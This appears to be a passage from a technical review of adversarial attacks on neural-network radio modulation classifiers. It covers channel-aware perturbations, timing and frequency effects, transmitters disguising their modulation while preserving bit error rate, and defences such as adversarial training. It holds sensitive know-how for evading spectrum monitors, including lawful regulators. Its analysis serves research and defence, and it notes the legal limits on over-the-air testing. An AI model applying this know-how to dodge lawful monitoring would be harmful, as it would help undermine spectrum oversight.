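Suppose $g=1$, so raising I raises the loss and changing Q does nothing. The attacker sends $r=0.1$. If $h=1$, the loss rises by 0.1. If $h=j$, the channel rotates the phase by 90 degrees and the perturbation arrives as $0.1j$, with the same power but entirely in Q, so the first-order effect is zero. A 60-degree rotation would halve the effect, and a 180-degree rotation would make the classifier more confident in the right answer.

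The same happens over a whole window if the channel rotates every sample by the same angle. A perturbation along the gradient loses its entire first-order effect when that angle is 90 degrees. An FGSM perturbation loses most of it, because the contributions from I and Q cancel if their gradient entries are similar in magnitude. Either perturbation can still do some harm through its power, as noise does, and through the curvature of the loss.

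An attacker who knows the channel can cancel its phase rotation by rotating the perturbation the opposite way before sending it. In the example, multiplying the perturbation by $h^{*}=-j$ gives $-0.1j$, which arrives as 0.1. But small movements change the channel's phase. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so moving the transmitter 1.5 cm closer to the receiver rotates the phase by 90 degrees. Someone walking with the transmitter covers that distance in about 10 milliseconds.

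In a self-protection attack, the channel rotates the signal and the perturbation together. If the classifier gives the same scores at every rotation, its gradient rotates with the signal and the perturbation keeps its full effect, but trained networks are only approximately invariant to rotation.

### A simulated fading channel

Kim and colleagues simulated a path from the attacker to the receiver with three kinds of loss. Path loss grows with distance, shadowing comes from obstacles, and Rayleigh fading occurs when many reflections reinforce or cancel each other at random. Their coefficient is

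$$h_{a,k}=K\left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^{\gamma}\psi\,h_{\text{ray},k}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $d_0$ a reference distance, $\psi$ the shadowing and $h_{\text{ray},k}$ the fading. They set $K=1$ and $d/d_0=10$, and chose $\gamma=2.7$ to represent an urban cellular network.

A path-loss exponent of 2.7 normally applies to power, which gives a loss of 27 dB at ten times the reference distance. The printed formula applies it to amplitude, which doubles the loss to 54 dB. Anyone reproducing the experiment should therefore check whether a quoted PNR refers to transmitted or received power.

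Fading also makes the received power unpredictable. In Rayleigh fading, the power falls more than 10 dB below its average about 10% of the time. An attacker who aims for a PSR of −15 dB without knowing the channel will sometimes deliver less than −25 dB, which may be too weak to change the label. A higher target makes the attack easier to detect when the channel is good.

Kim and colleagues tested attacks on VT-CNN2 using RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. They first sent Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box perturbation through the channel without adjusting it. At low PNR, the classifier was almost as accurate as without an attack. Average path loss can't fully explain this, because perturbations designed for the channel had the same power budget and suffered the same path loss but reduced accuracy much more.

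### Inverting the channel or following it

Channel inversion divides each sample of the perturbation by its channel coefficient, so that the perturbation arrives in exactly the intended shape. However, it uses most of the power on the samples that the channel weakens most.

Conjugate weighting multiplies each sample by $h_{a,k}^{*}$ instead. This also corrects the phase, but it puts more power where the channel is strong. It follows from the linear approximation. The attacker wants to maximise

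$$\operatorname{Re}\sum_k g_k^{*}\,h_{a,k}\,r_k$$

with the norm of $r$ at most $p$, and the best choice is $r_k\propto h_{a,k}^{*}\,g_k$.

Suppose a window has two samples with equal gradients of 1, channel coefficients of 1 and 0.1, and a permitted norm of 1:

| Method | Sent | Received | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.071 | 0.78 |
| Channel inversion | 0.100, 0.995 | 0.100, 0.100 | 0.20 |
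| Conjugate weighting | 0.995, 0.100 | 0.995, 0.010 | 1.00 |

Inversion puts 99% of the power into the second sample and would need about 14 dB more power to match conjugate weighting. It does worse than no correction because this channel doesn't rotate the phase.

Kim and colleagues also tried a compromise that minimises the squared difference between the received perturbation and a scaled copy of the intended one. It multiplies each sample by

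$$\frac{h_{a,k}^{*}}{|h_{a,k}|^2+\lambda}$$

which equals channel inversion when $\lambda=0$ and approaches conjugate weighting, apart from the scale, when $\lambda$ is large.

In the simulations, untargeted conjugate weighting reduced accuracy more than the other attacks at most PNRs, and channel inversion did relatively poorly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the untargeted version beat the targeted one because it can move in any direction, whereas a targeted attack with 11 modulations is limited to 10 directions.

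The ranking of the three methods depends on how fast the channel changes. If the coefficient is constant throughout a window, inversion and conjugate weighting produce the same perturbation once the attacker scales them to the same power. The methods performed differently, so the simulated coefficients must have varied within the window. Real channels often change more slowly. At 5 GHz and walking speed, the phase of a direct path changes by only about 1 degree in 128 microseconds. Correcting the phase still matters in such a channel, but these methods would do it about equally well.

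### Knowing the channel or knowing the signal

Kim and colleagues then limited what the attacker knew. One attacker knew the exact channel but not the signal, and combined perturbations from 40 previously collected windows into a universal one. Another knew the exact signal but only the distribution of the channel. This attacker drew random channels from it, computed a perturbation for each, and kept the first principal component of those perturbations.

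The attacker who knew the channel did more damage. At high PNR, this universal perturbation beat channel inversion by an attacker who knew both the channel and the signal. The conference version, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, reports the same pattern. The later paper adds a neural network that compresses and combines the sample perturbations. This network worked better than principal components when the attacker knew the channel and about as well otherwise.

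The linear approximation helps explain the result. If each sample's phase rotates by an unknown random amount, no fixed perturbation has a first-order effect on average. A slowly changing channel is easier to attack because it rotates the whole window by one angle, and the attacker can look for a perturbation that works at many angles. Knowing the channel may therefore help the attacker less outside this simulation.

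Learning the channel is also harder in practice than in simulation. An attacker can estimate the path to a receiver when that receiver transmits on the same frequency, because the path is the same in both directions. This can work against a spectrum-sharing radio, which has to transmit at some point, but not against a passive eavesdropper. A separate emitter would have to estimate the path to an eavesdropper from geometry, which can't give its length to within the centimetre or two needed to predict the phase. Results that assume exact channel knowledge are therefore an upper bound on the attack's success against an eavesdropper.

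Zhang, Fu and colleagues instead train their generator to produce perturbations that still cause an error after both signal and perturbation have passed through a channel model. They point out that variation between channels gives the defender some protection, which disappears if an attacker finds a perturbation that works on every channel.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that attacks that ignore the channel still reduced accuracy significantly, but their channel only added noise and did not rotate the phase. They note that unmodified attacks may be less effective in fading and more effective when the attacker is close to the receiver. The difference in channels may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Kim and colleagues.

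### One perturbation for two receivers

Each receiver has its own path from the attacker, so a perturbation designed for one may arrive at another with the wrong phases. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers with classifiers of the same design but different training data. A perturbation built for receiver 1 had no effect on receiver 2. The difference in training data probably contributed little to this failure, since perturbations usually transfer well between such similar networks.

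To mislead several receivers with one transmission, the attacker can compute a perturbation for each and add them up. A better method combines the gradients before choosing the target modulation:

$$r\propto-\sum_i w_i\,H_i^{*}\,\nabla L_i$$

$H_i$ contains the channel coefficients to receiver $i$, $L_i$ is that receiver's loss for the target modulation, and $w_i$ is its weight. Because of the minus sign, the perturbation lowers this loss. The attacker repeats the calculation for each target modulation and picks the one that misleads the most receivers.

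This joint design beat the sum of separate perturbations at every PNR tested. An attack counted as successful only if both classifiers were wrong. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same distribution. When the fading to receiver 2 had twice the variance, the best weights favored the weaker path, with two thirds for receiver 1 and one third for receiver 2.

To broadcast one perturbation against several receivers, the attacker still needs to know each receiver's classifier, input and channel. If the perturbation arrives at the receivers with different phases, it can have the best phase at all of them only if it has enough degrees of freedom, and each added receiver uses up some of these. Broadcasting is therefore hard to carry out against receivers whose positions the attacker doesn't know.

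### When the classifier's window starts late

A timing error can move the perturbation relative to the signal when a separate emitter sends the perturbation. It can also move the classifier's window relative to both. This affects even a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, because the start of each eavesdropper window is unknown at the transmitter.

Flowers and colleagues simulated the second kind with FGSM on RML2016.10a. At a PSR of −12 dB, starting the window four samples late restored about 20 percentage points of accuracy. Shifts of more than eight samples (one symbol) did not weaken the attack much further.

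After a shift of four samples, 124 of the 128 samples still carry the perturbation designed for that stretch of signal. The four lost samples therefore can't explain the recovery. The network's fully connected layers treat each position in the window differently, so the same perturbation can lose part of its effect when it is shifted by a few positions.

Flowers and colleagues consider this kind of timing error nearly certain. An eavesdropper that detects a signal by its energy may notice it late, and one with limited computing time may skip parts of the signal between windows. An eavesdropper may also classify overlapping windows and combine the results, so the transmitter's perturbation would have to work at many time offsets.

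Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler shifted the perturbation relative to the signal when attacking their classifier for Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. A shift of one sample considerably weakened the attack, and it kept weakening until the shift reached about 100 of the window's 512 samples, whereas the attack on VT-CNN2 had stopped weakening after about ten. Even at 100 samples, the perturbation did more harm than noise of equal power.

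At 20 million samples per second, radio waves travel 15 metres between samples. An attacker using a separate emitter would need to know the path lengths to within 15 metres, even if they knew the signal in advance.

They also applied each perturbation to a later window. The attack on the protocol data weakened gradually and levelled off at a shift of about 50 windows, unlike the attack on the shuffled windows of RML2016.10a. This is probably because successive protocol windows start only one sample apart, so a shift of 50 windows could mean a delay of 50 samples. Neither test directly measures how many full windows an attack can be delayed before it stops working.

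### Frequency errors

Frequency errors turn the phase a little more with every sample. If the offset is a fraction $f_o$ of the sample rate, the phase turns over a window of $N$ samples by

$$360^\circ\times f_o\times N$$

An offset of 0.1% turns the phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples and by 369 degrees over 1,024.

Such offsets are realistic. At 5 GHz, two oscillators that are each accurate to within one part per million can differ by up to 10 kHz, which is 0.1% of a sampling rate of 10 million samples per second.

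Flowers and colleagues tested how frequency offsets affect attacks in which a transmitter perturbs its own signal. Their classifier for five digital modulations was trained on signals with offsets of up to 1%, and it classified clean signals in that range well. Yet an offset of 0.1%, the smallest they tried, raised its accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points at both 10 and 20 dB $E_s/N_0$.

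The offset rotated the signal and perturbation together, so they stayed aligned. The likely explanation is that the network recognises a rotating signal but does not respond to a rotating perturbation in exactly the same way. An attacker could allow for this by computing the gradient over a range of offsets instead of only at zero.

Frequency error is a worse problem for a separate emitter because its oscillator differs from the transmitter's, so the perturbation rotates relative to the signal. If the perturbation is aligned at the start of the window and the gradient is spread evenly, a frequency offset of 0.1% of the sample rate leaves about 90% of the first-order effect over 128 samples but only about 2% over 1,024. In the longer window, the perturbation makes about one full turn, and its effects nearly cancel. Long windows help FGSM when the perturbation stays aligned, but they make a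 separate emitter's frequency errors much more damaging to the attack.

### Sending the perturbation only part of the time

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler also simulated an attacker who listens to the start of a transmission and then perturbs only part of each window to avoid detection. On the protocol classifier, the attack remained effective when fewer than 50 of the 512 samples were missing. With 300 missing, it still reduced accuracy more than noise of equal power.

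On VT-CNN2, the attack weakened almost in proportion to the number of missing samples once more than ten were missing. The linear approximation roughly predicts this, because each sample contributes separately to the rise in loss.

Interrupting the perturbation also lowers its average power. With 300 of 512 samples missing, the power falls by 3.8 dB and, if the gradient is spread evenly, the first-order effect falls to about 41%. Lowering the power of a continuous perturbation by the same 3.8 dB would leave 64% of the effect, so transmitting continuously at a lower level is a better way to reduce average power. Interruptions make more sense if the device has to stop transmitting to listen.

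These results assume perfect synchronisation and a gradient computed from the whole window, so they too are an upper bound for a separate emitter.

### Experiments with real radios

Some experiments described as realistic use real signals but simulate the attack's path. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used Wi-Fi signals that a software-defined radio had recorded from transmitters one metre apart, and simulated the eavesdropper next to the radio. Such recordings include real hardware faults and noise but can't show whether a transmitted perturbation would reach a second receiver intact.

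Sandler and colleagues transmitted perturbations from an Ettus X300 to an Ettus N200 at 5 GHz, with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. They computed the perturbations with full knowledge of the classifier. In one test, the X300 sent signals that were already perturbed. In the other, it sent only the perturbation, while the N200 sent and received the wanted signal through separate antennas.

| | Perturbation sent with the signal | Perturbation sent separately |
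|---|---|---|
| Signal's path | X300 to N200, 4 to 16 feet | N200 back to itself |
| Perturbation's path | Same as the signal | X300 to N200, line of sight |
| Timing | Perturbation fixed to the signal | Random delay |
| Clocks | Joined by a cable | Cable described for the over-the-air set-up generally |
| Compared with | Simulation | Sending both from one device |
| Result | Almost no loss of effect | Moderate loss of effect, plotted only |

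When signals were sent 4 feet over the air, accuracy was lower than in simulation by 5.4% without an attack and by 3.7% with one. If these are percentage points, the attack reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points less over the air than in simulation. Sandler and colleagues attribute the lower over-the-air accuracy to training the classifier only on simulated signals.

Received power fell by 11.8 dB between 4 and 16 feet, but accuracy changed by less than 1% with or without the attack, even in the test without line of sight. Quadrupling the distance reduces received power by 12 dB in free space, so the measured loss shows little sign of severe fading. The RadioML signals also started with an SNR above 25 dB. In the paper's simulation, noise added afterwards could eliminate the effect of universal perturbations, but these tests were far from that condition.

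On a second set of 16 digital modulations, they also transmitted Gaussian noise and randomly shuffled perturbations of the same magnitude. As in simulation, neither reduced accuracy substantially.

Sandler and colleagues randomly rotated the phase of the training signals before each step of computing the perturbation, and found this crucial for universal perturbations to work over the air. The rotation helps the perturbation work at many phases, which is necessary when it comes from a separate emitter and the channel is unknown. It can't compensate for phase drift within a window.

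The test with a separate emitter is the best evidence in these experiments that the attack doesn't always need exact timing. But the wanted signal travelled between two antennas on the same radio, so its transmitter and receiver could share an oscillator. A cable also synchronized the emitter's clock with that radio's, so the perturbation had no frequency offset either. Repeating the test with three independent radios would show how effective the attack remains when their clocks aren't synchronized.

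A related experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* attacked a system that identifies devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. The experiment used ten commercial transmitters and a software-defined radio as the receiver. The attacks made the classifier attribute up to 98.9% of packets to a chosen device. The researchers also varied the surrogate network, the devices and the time of the attack.

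### What a lawful test requires

A perturbation sent through an antenna can interfere with other people's radios, even if it is weaker than the signal under test. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission enforces section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids wilful or malicious interference with licensed or authorised stations. The ban has no exception for research. Other countries have similar laws.

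The safest test sends all signals through cables. A combiner adds the perturbation to the signal, and attenuators reduce the combined signal to a level the receiver can handle. The tester can then introduce known delays, phase shifts and frequency offsets, and use a channel emulator to add echoes and fading. Comparing results with the clocks locked together and with them running independently shows how much the attack depends on a shared frequency reference.

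A tester can use antennas in a shielded chamber if the shielding works at the test frequency and no signal leaks out through cables or doors. The chamber's reflections still differ from those of a street or an office.

A test in the open needs authorisation for the frequency, power and place. The Federal Communications Commission issues experimental licences for such tests, on condition that they don't cause harmful interference to authorised services. The exact frequency matters because the band just below Wi-Fi's 5 GHz channels, which start at about 5.15 GHz, is allocated to aeronautical navigation. A licence to transmit doesn't give permission to attack someone else's receiver, so the tester should use only radios whose owners have agreed to take part.

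## Testing a transmitter that hides its own modulation

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal has every symbol in advance and can align the perturbation exactly, but the perturbation also reaches the intended receiver. In the simplest version of the attack, this receiver has no information about the perturbation and can't subtract it, so it decodes some bits wrongly. A tester therefore has to measure both the eavesdropper's classification accuracy and the intended receiver's bit error rate (BER), the share of transmitted bits it decodes wrongly.

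### What each modulation pays

Flowers and colleagues added white-box FGSM perturbations to signals in four digital modulations, then sent the perturbed signals through simulated noise to a classifier and a conventional receiver. The receiver was perfectly synchronised and used no error correction.

For BPSK, starting from an $E_s/N_0$ of 10 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to restore the original BER at a PSR of −8 dB, and about 4 dB more at −4 dB. For QPSK, about 4 dB more power restored the BER while classification accuracy stayed below 20%. With 8PSK, perturbations at −8 dB or stronger caused bit errors even without noise. With QAM16 and no noise, about 16% of the bits were wrong at a PSR of −4 dB and about 25% at 0 dB. At those strengths, the QAM16 transmitter often harmed its own link more than the eavesdropper.

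The distance between constellation points explains most of this. A receiver picks the wrong point when the received value moves more than halfway to a neighbour. If the signal's energy per symbol is 1, an FGSM perturbation at −8 dB has an energy of 0.158, half in I and half in Q. When its signs stay the same throughout a symbol, it shifts the received value by $\sqrt{0.079}\approx0.28$ along each axis. In the worst case, the shift is towards the nearest boundary. Raising the transmit power enlarges the signal and the perturbation together, so restoring the original margin against noise takes

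$$20\log_{10}\frac{d}{d-s}\ \text{dB}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the boundary and $s$ is the part of the shift that points towards it.

| Modulation | Distance to boundary | Distance left at PSR −8 dB | Extra power, calculated | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.00 | 0.72 | 2.9 dB | About 2 dB |
| QPSK | 0.71 | 0.43 | 4.4 dB | About 4 dB |
| 8PSK | 0.38 | 0.01 | 28 dB | Bit errors without noise |
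| QAM16 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 19 dB | Bit errors without noise |

The calculation is slightly too pessimistic for BPSK, probably because FGSM's signs often change within a symbol and the receiver's filter averages them out. Flowers and colleagues don't give the PSR for the QPSK figure, but the close match suggests it was also −8 dB. At −4 dB, the shift grows to 0.45, more than the 0.32 between a QAM16 point and the nearest decision boundary. Raising the transmit power can't remove the resulting errors because the perturbation grows with the signal.

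For QAM16, weaker perturbations misled the classifier when the eavesdropper received the signal clearly. Flowers and colleagues suggest lowering the transmit power or steering the beam away instead if the eavesdropper's reception is already poor.

### Perturbing what the receiver ignores

At eight samples per symbol, the classifier receives 16 numbers for every symbol. A QPSK receiver reduces them to two, and a BPSK receiver to one. A perturbation that leaves those reduced values unchanged causes no bit errors, even if it makes the classifier misidentify the modulation. FGSM is not designed to find such a perturbation, although half of its power is harmless to BPSK because it falls in Q.

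When transmit power is limited, the perturbation can be much stronger if the receiver ignores it. *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification* (2020) considers a transmitter that gives the signal just enough power for the intended receiver to decode it and uses the rest for the perturbation. Suppose full power would produce an SNR of 15 dB and decoding needs 14 dB. A perturbation that the receiver ignores could take 21% of the power, for a PSR of −5.9 dB. One that acts like noise could take only 0.8%, for a PSR of −21 dB.

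Most of the harmless directions lie outside the signal's band, where an eavesdropper can filter out any perturbation. With the pulse shape that Flowers and colleagues used, the signal occupies about 17% of the digitised band. Within the signal's band, a QPSK receiver uses about three quarters of the available directions.

### Putting the bit error rate into the attack

Hameed and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on the clean signal and then scaled the sum back to the original power, so a stronger perturbation left less power for the message. They simulated eight modulations with a code that sends three bits for every two data bits. At a PSR of −11.5 dB and an SNR of 20 dB, the average accuracy of a neural classifier fell from 87% to 33%, but the effect varied greatly:

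| Modulation | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with PGD | Bit errors at the intended receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% | None observed |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96% | None observed |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% | None observed |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% | None observed |
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% | Few at high SNR |
| PAM4 | 100% | 9.6% | Few at high SNR |
| QAM16 | 48% | 37.6% | Many |
| QAM64 | 52.6% | 37.6% | Most |

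The perturbation had the greatest downside for QAM16 and QAM64 and did little to hide them. The classifier already struggled to tell them apart, so its accuracy fell by only 10 to 15 percentage points.

To reduce the bit errors, Hameed and colleagues made the BER part of the objective. This is difficult with a gradient method because a tiny change to a signal usually changes no decoded bits, which makes the gradient zero. They estimated a usable gradient by trial instead. For each of $K=400$ random patterns $r_k$ of +1 and −1, they added a small multiple $\eta$ of the pattern to the signal, subtracted the same multiple, and compared the two error rates:

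$$\nabla e\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e(y+\eta r_k)-e(y-\eta r_k)}{2\eta}\,r_k$$

Here $e$ is the BER. Two methods use this estimate. The weighted method maximises the classifier's loss minus $\lambda$ times the BER. The orthogonal method removes the part of the classifier's gradient that points along the BER gradient, then steps along the rest. If the classifier's gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the BER rises fastest along (1, 0), the orthogonal method steps along (0, 0.8).

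At SNRs of 12 dB and above, the orthogonal method and the weighted method with a large $\lambda$ misled the classifier about as well as plain PGD and caused considerably fewer bit errors. QAM64 still had far more bit errors than it did without a perturbation. The orthogonal method has the practical advantage of not requiring a choice of $\lambda$.

In some tests, $\lambda$ was as high as $10^{20}$. Such a large value can work because each PGD step uses only the sign of the combined gradient. The BER term decides the direction whenever the random trials change the BER, and the classifier term decides it only when they don't, so PGD deals with bit errors first.

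These methods are far too slow for live transmission. A batch of signals needs 16,000 decodings, two for each of 400 patterns at each of 20 steps. Hameed and colleagues saved time by measuring one BER over 100 windows, so the transmitter would have to hold back all 100 windows before sending the first.

A stronger error-correcting code also helps. With two bits sent per data bit instead of one and a half, the weighted method brought QAM64's BER to zero at SNRs of 16 dB and above. However, each transmitted symbol then carries 25% less data.

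### Training a network to write the signal

DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, moved the heavy computation to a training phase. They trained a small convolutional network for each modulation to turn a clean signal into a disguised one in a single pass. Training minimised

$$\alpha\big[-\ln(1-p_s)\big]+\beta\,\big[\text{BER}\times\text{EVM}\big]+\gamma\,\frac{E_p}{E_s},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

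where $p_s$ is the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation and $E_p/E_s$ is the PSR as a plain ratio. EVM, the error vector magnitude, is the distance between the original and perturbed symbols. Since the BER supplies no gradient, the EVM gives the direction of each correction and the BER sets its size.

The bit error rate (BER) was measured after decoding, which favours perturbations whose errors the code can repair. For example, the Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four data bits and corrects one wrong bit in each group of seven, so it can repair two errors only if they fall in separate groups. The network received no description of the code and had to learn from the BER alone which error patterns were correctable.

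With QPSK and this code, the trained network reached a BER of $10^{-3}$ at 1.5 to 2 dB less SNR than a network trained without the code. The comparison seems to be with an uncoded link, so the code probably accounts for part of the gain. Sending seven bits for every four data bits also adds 2.4 dB to the energy per data bit, which would cancel the gain. A better test gives both networks the same coded signal. In that test, DelVecchio and colleagues still report a roughly 25% improvement in communication, but the eavesdropper's accuracy also rose slightly.

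An earlier version of this method put much of the perturbation outside the signal's band and raised the total power by 8 to 10%. The newer network kept the total power constant and moved more of the perturbation into the band, but some remained outside. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley, 2020) replaced the power term with one that compares the frequency spectra of the perturbation and the original signal.

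Scoring the difference with mean squared error barely improved on the power term. Huber loss, which gives less weight to very large differences, kept the perturbation much more firmly in band, but at the same weights it caused many more bit errors. Raising the weight on communication from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the errors and made evasion less effective, but hardly changed the spectrum. The limited room inside the band would explain this conflict between communication and evasion, since the intended receiver's filter passes that band too.

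Wen and colleagues used a band-limited perturbation that survived the eavesdropper's filter. They also removed the perturbation from the parts of the window that mattered less to the classifier. But they didn't measure the bit error rate, so their results don't show whether the intended receiver could still decode the message.

### Disguising the modulation without computing gradients

Some later methods change the receiver too. In *Waveform Manipulation Against DNN-based Modulation Classification Attacks* (2023), the transmitter adds an obfuscating signal to the data portion of each frame, then encrypts the signal's parameters and sends them to the intended receiver. It leaves the preamble unchanged so that an eavesdropper can't use that known sequence to work out the added signal.

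In *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, Wang and Wang (2026) change the constellation itself. To disguise QPSK as QAM16, their transmitter replaces each QPSK point with a randomly chosen QAM16 point from the same quadrant. The receiver demodulates the signal as QAM16 and keeps only the quadrant. When all four points in a quadrant were equally likely, the accuracy of four neural classifiers fell to zero as the SNR rose. The method requires no knowledge of the classifier because the signal actually has a QAM16 constellation.

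The BER lay between those of ordinary QPSK and ordinary QAM16, as expected from the geometry. The inner points are 0.32 from the quadrant boundary, compared with 0.71 in QPSK, but confusing two points in the same quadrant causes no bit errors. The disguise offers little secrecy once an eavesdropper suspects it, since anyone who demodulates the QAM16 signal also learns the quadrants. Wang and Wang reply that the eavesdropper doesn't know how the transmitter groups the points and that the grouping can change during communication.

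They can also make 16PSK look like a nine-point constellation by encoding part of the message in how long each symbol lasts. This lowered the BER at high SNR. But each symbol lasts one or two periods, averaging 1.5 if both are equally common, so the link carries a third less data in the same time. A slower ordinary modulation would also reduce errors and would be a fairer baseline. For transmitters with several antennas, they describe versions that work with an unmodified receiver.

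Wang and Wang argue that adversarial perturbations have little effect on classifiers built on expert features. But when Hameed and colleagues attacked one such classifier, a decision tree, it was usually less accurate than the neural network.

### Comparing methods at equal total power

The most useful comparison plots the eavesdropper's classification accuracy against the intended receiver's BER, with one curve per method and one point per perturbation strength. At a given BER, the better method is the one with the lower accuracy. The transmitter's total power must be the same at every point. If $x$ is a clean window and $r$ its perturbation, the tester sends

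$$\alpha(x+r),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|x+r\|_2}$$

This correction affects the results of Flowers and colleagues, who added the perturbation to a signal of fixed energy. At −8 dB, a perturbation uncorrelated with the signal raises the total power by about 16%, or 0.6 dB, so the true penalty for BPSK is closer to 2.6 dB than 2 dB. If the methods use different codes or symbol durations, the tester should also match their data rates.

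The eavesdropper's accuracy should be plotted against BER separately for each modulation. Hameed and colleagues compared the BER of individual modulations with accuracy averaged over all eight, which made the perturbation look more useful for QAM16 than it was. Each plot should also include a curve for an unperturbed transmitter that lowers its power, because lowering power also increases the BER and reduces the eavesdropper's accuracy. For QAM16, Flowers and colleagues found that strong perturbations hid the modulation less well than no perturbation at the same BER.

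The receiver and the eavesdropper should have independent noise. The tester should state both SNRs, because an eavesdropper close to the transmitter may receive a much cleaner signal than the receiver does. Measuring a low BER takes many bits. If the receiver decodes 100,000 independent bits without an error, the tester can conclude only that the BER is probably below 0.003%.

### Privacy or evasion of a lawful monitor

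Flowers and colleagues take no position on whether self-protection is a threat or a safeguard. They call the transmitter the adversary, while Hameed and colleagues call the eavesdropper the intruder and the perturbation a defence, but the calculations are the same.

In the privacy interpretation, the transmitter is a user whose signal someone else is intercepting. Hameed and colleagues see hidden modulation as an extra layer of protection alongside encryption, or as a help to small devices that can't encrypt strongly. The second use is doubtful for PGD, since a device too limited for strong encryption could hardly run a neural network 20 times per window. Hiding the modulation also protects the message only weakly, because an eavesdropper can record the signal and try all eight candidate modulations later. Hidden modulation is more useful against a jammer that has to choose its response immediately.

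The eavesdropper may instead be a regulator or another authority entitled to monitor the spectrum. Wen and colleagues list detecting illegal signal sources among the uses of modulation classifiers, although they present their attack as a way to protect users. An unlicensed transmitter could use the same attack to disguise its signal, but a monitor could still measure its frequency, power and direction without knowing the modulation.

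A classifier can be useful even without finding the right label. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues point out that one able to reject suspicious signals alerts its operator to the deception and avoids futile decoding attempts. The operator also has reason to keep the monitor's signal processing secret. In tests on identifying individual transmitters, *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* found that a transmitter could mislead the eavesdropper when it knew the classifier and how the eavesdropper converted signals into spectra.

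Someone assessing how well the perturbation protects a transmitter's privacy should assume that the transmitter has only a surrogate model and that the eavesdropper filters the signal, because a white-box result would overstate the protection. A test of a monitor should instead give the transmitter full knowledge of the monitor's model and look for the worst case. Both tests can exclude perturbations that prevent the intended receiver from decoding the message, since a transmitter would have no reason to use them.

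## Defending the classifier and checking that the defence holds

The operator of a modulation classifier can retrain it on perturbed signals, add noise to its input, clean each window before classification, combine several networks, or reject suspicious windows. Most of these defences showed large gains in published tests. But many of the tests used perturbations computed without regard to the defence, and an attacker who knew about the defence would compute them differently.

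### Training on perturbed signals

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on clean windows. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even under the worst permitted perturbation. Maroto and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|r_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+r_i,\,y_i)$$

where $\|r_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in window $i$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between the two:

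1. Take a labelled window and compute a perturbation for it with FGSM or PGD, using the network's current weights.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed window.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
4. Repeat for every window, many times over, with fresh perturbations each time.

During training, an attack of $K$ steps needs $K$ extra gradients per window. Maroto and colleagues used seven steps, so training takes about eight times as much computation. Classification takes the same amount of computation as before.

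Two networks were trained on a million windows of RML2018.01a, and each was attacked with 20 steps of PGD computed on its defended weights. Even the undefended networks have low accuracy because the figures average over all SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Random guessing among the 24 modulations would give about 4% accuracy.

| Network | Trained against | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
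|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, longer filters | Nothing | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| | PSR −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| | PSR −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | Nothing | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| | PSR −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| | PSR −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Training against stronger perturbations made VT-CNN2 more robust but not ResNet, so the training strength needs tuning for each network.

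The price is high for ResNet. At a PSR of −20 dB, training against that strength gained 14.8 points under attack and lost 24.7 points without one. If a share $q$ of all windows is under attack, the defended network is more accurate overall only when

$$14.8\,q>24.7\,(1-q)$$

which means that attacks must affect more than 63% of windows. For VT-CNN2, which gained 20 points and lost 8, the threshold is 29%. A monitor that seldom meets an attacker would do better on average with the undefended network, though an operator may care more about the few hostile signals than about the average.

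Maroto and colleagues also added noise 20 dB below the signal after computing the perturbation, to represent the radio path. At a PSR of −20 dB, the noise raised the undefended ResNet's accuracy from 17.7% to 25.1%, but the defended ResNet's only from 32.5% to 32.8%. This reduced the benefit of the defence from 14.8 percentage points to 7.7. Direct-access tests therefore overstate both the benefit of this defence and the strength of the attack.

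### Estimating the attack's strength first

Training a network against one perturbation strength can reduce its accuracy at another. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler retrained VT-CNN2 with FGSM perturbations at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The retraining helped against attacks at 0.001 and above, but could leave the classifier less accurate than the original when the attack was much weaker than the training perturbations. Training at the attacker's exact $\varepsilon$ gave the best results, but the defender doesn't know that value in advance.

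In a two-step defence, a recurrent network first estimates the attack strength by assigning each window to one of four levels: no attack, or an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005. The window then goes to a copy of the classifier trained for that level. The recurrent network picked the right level 72% of the time and the right or an adjacent level 97% of the time.

At high SNR and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 60%, which matches the paper's claimed gain of up to 50 points. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy from the original network's roughly 80% to about 76%, and the drop was larger between −10 and 10 dB. The operator also has to train and store several classifiers and run the estimator on every window.

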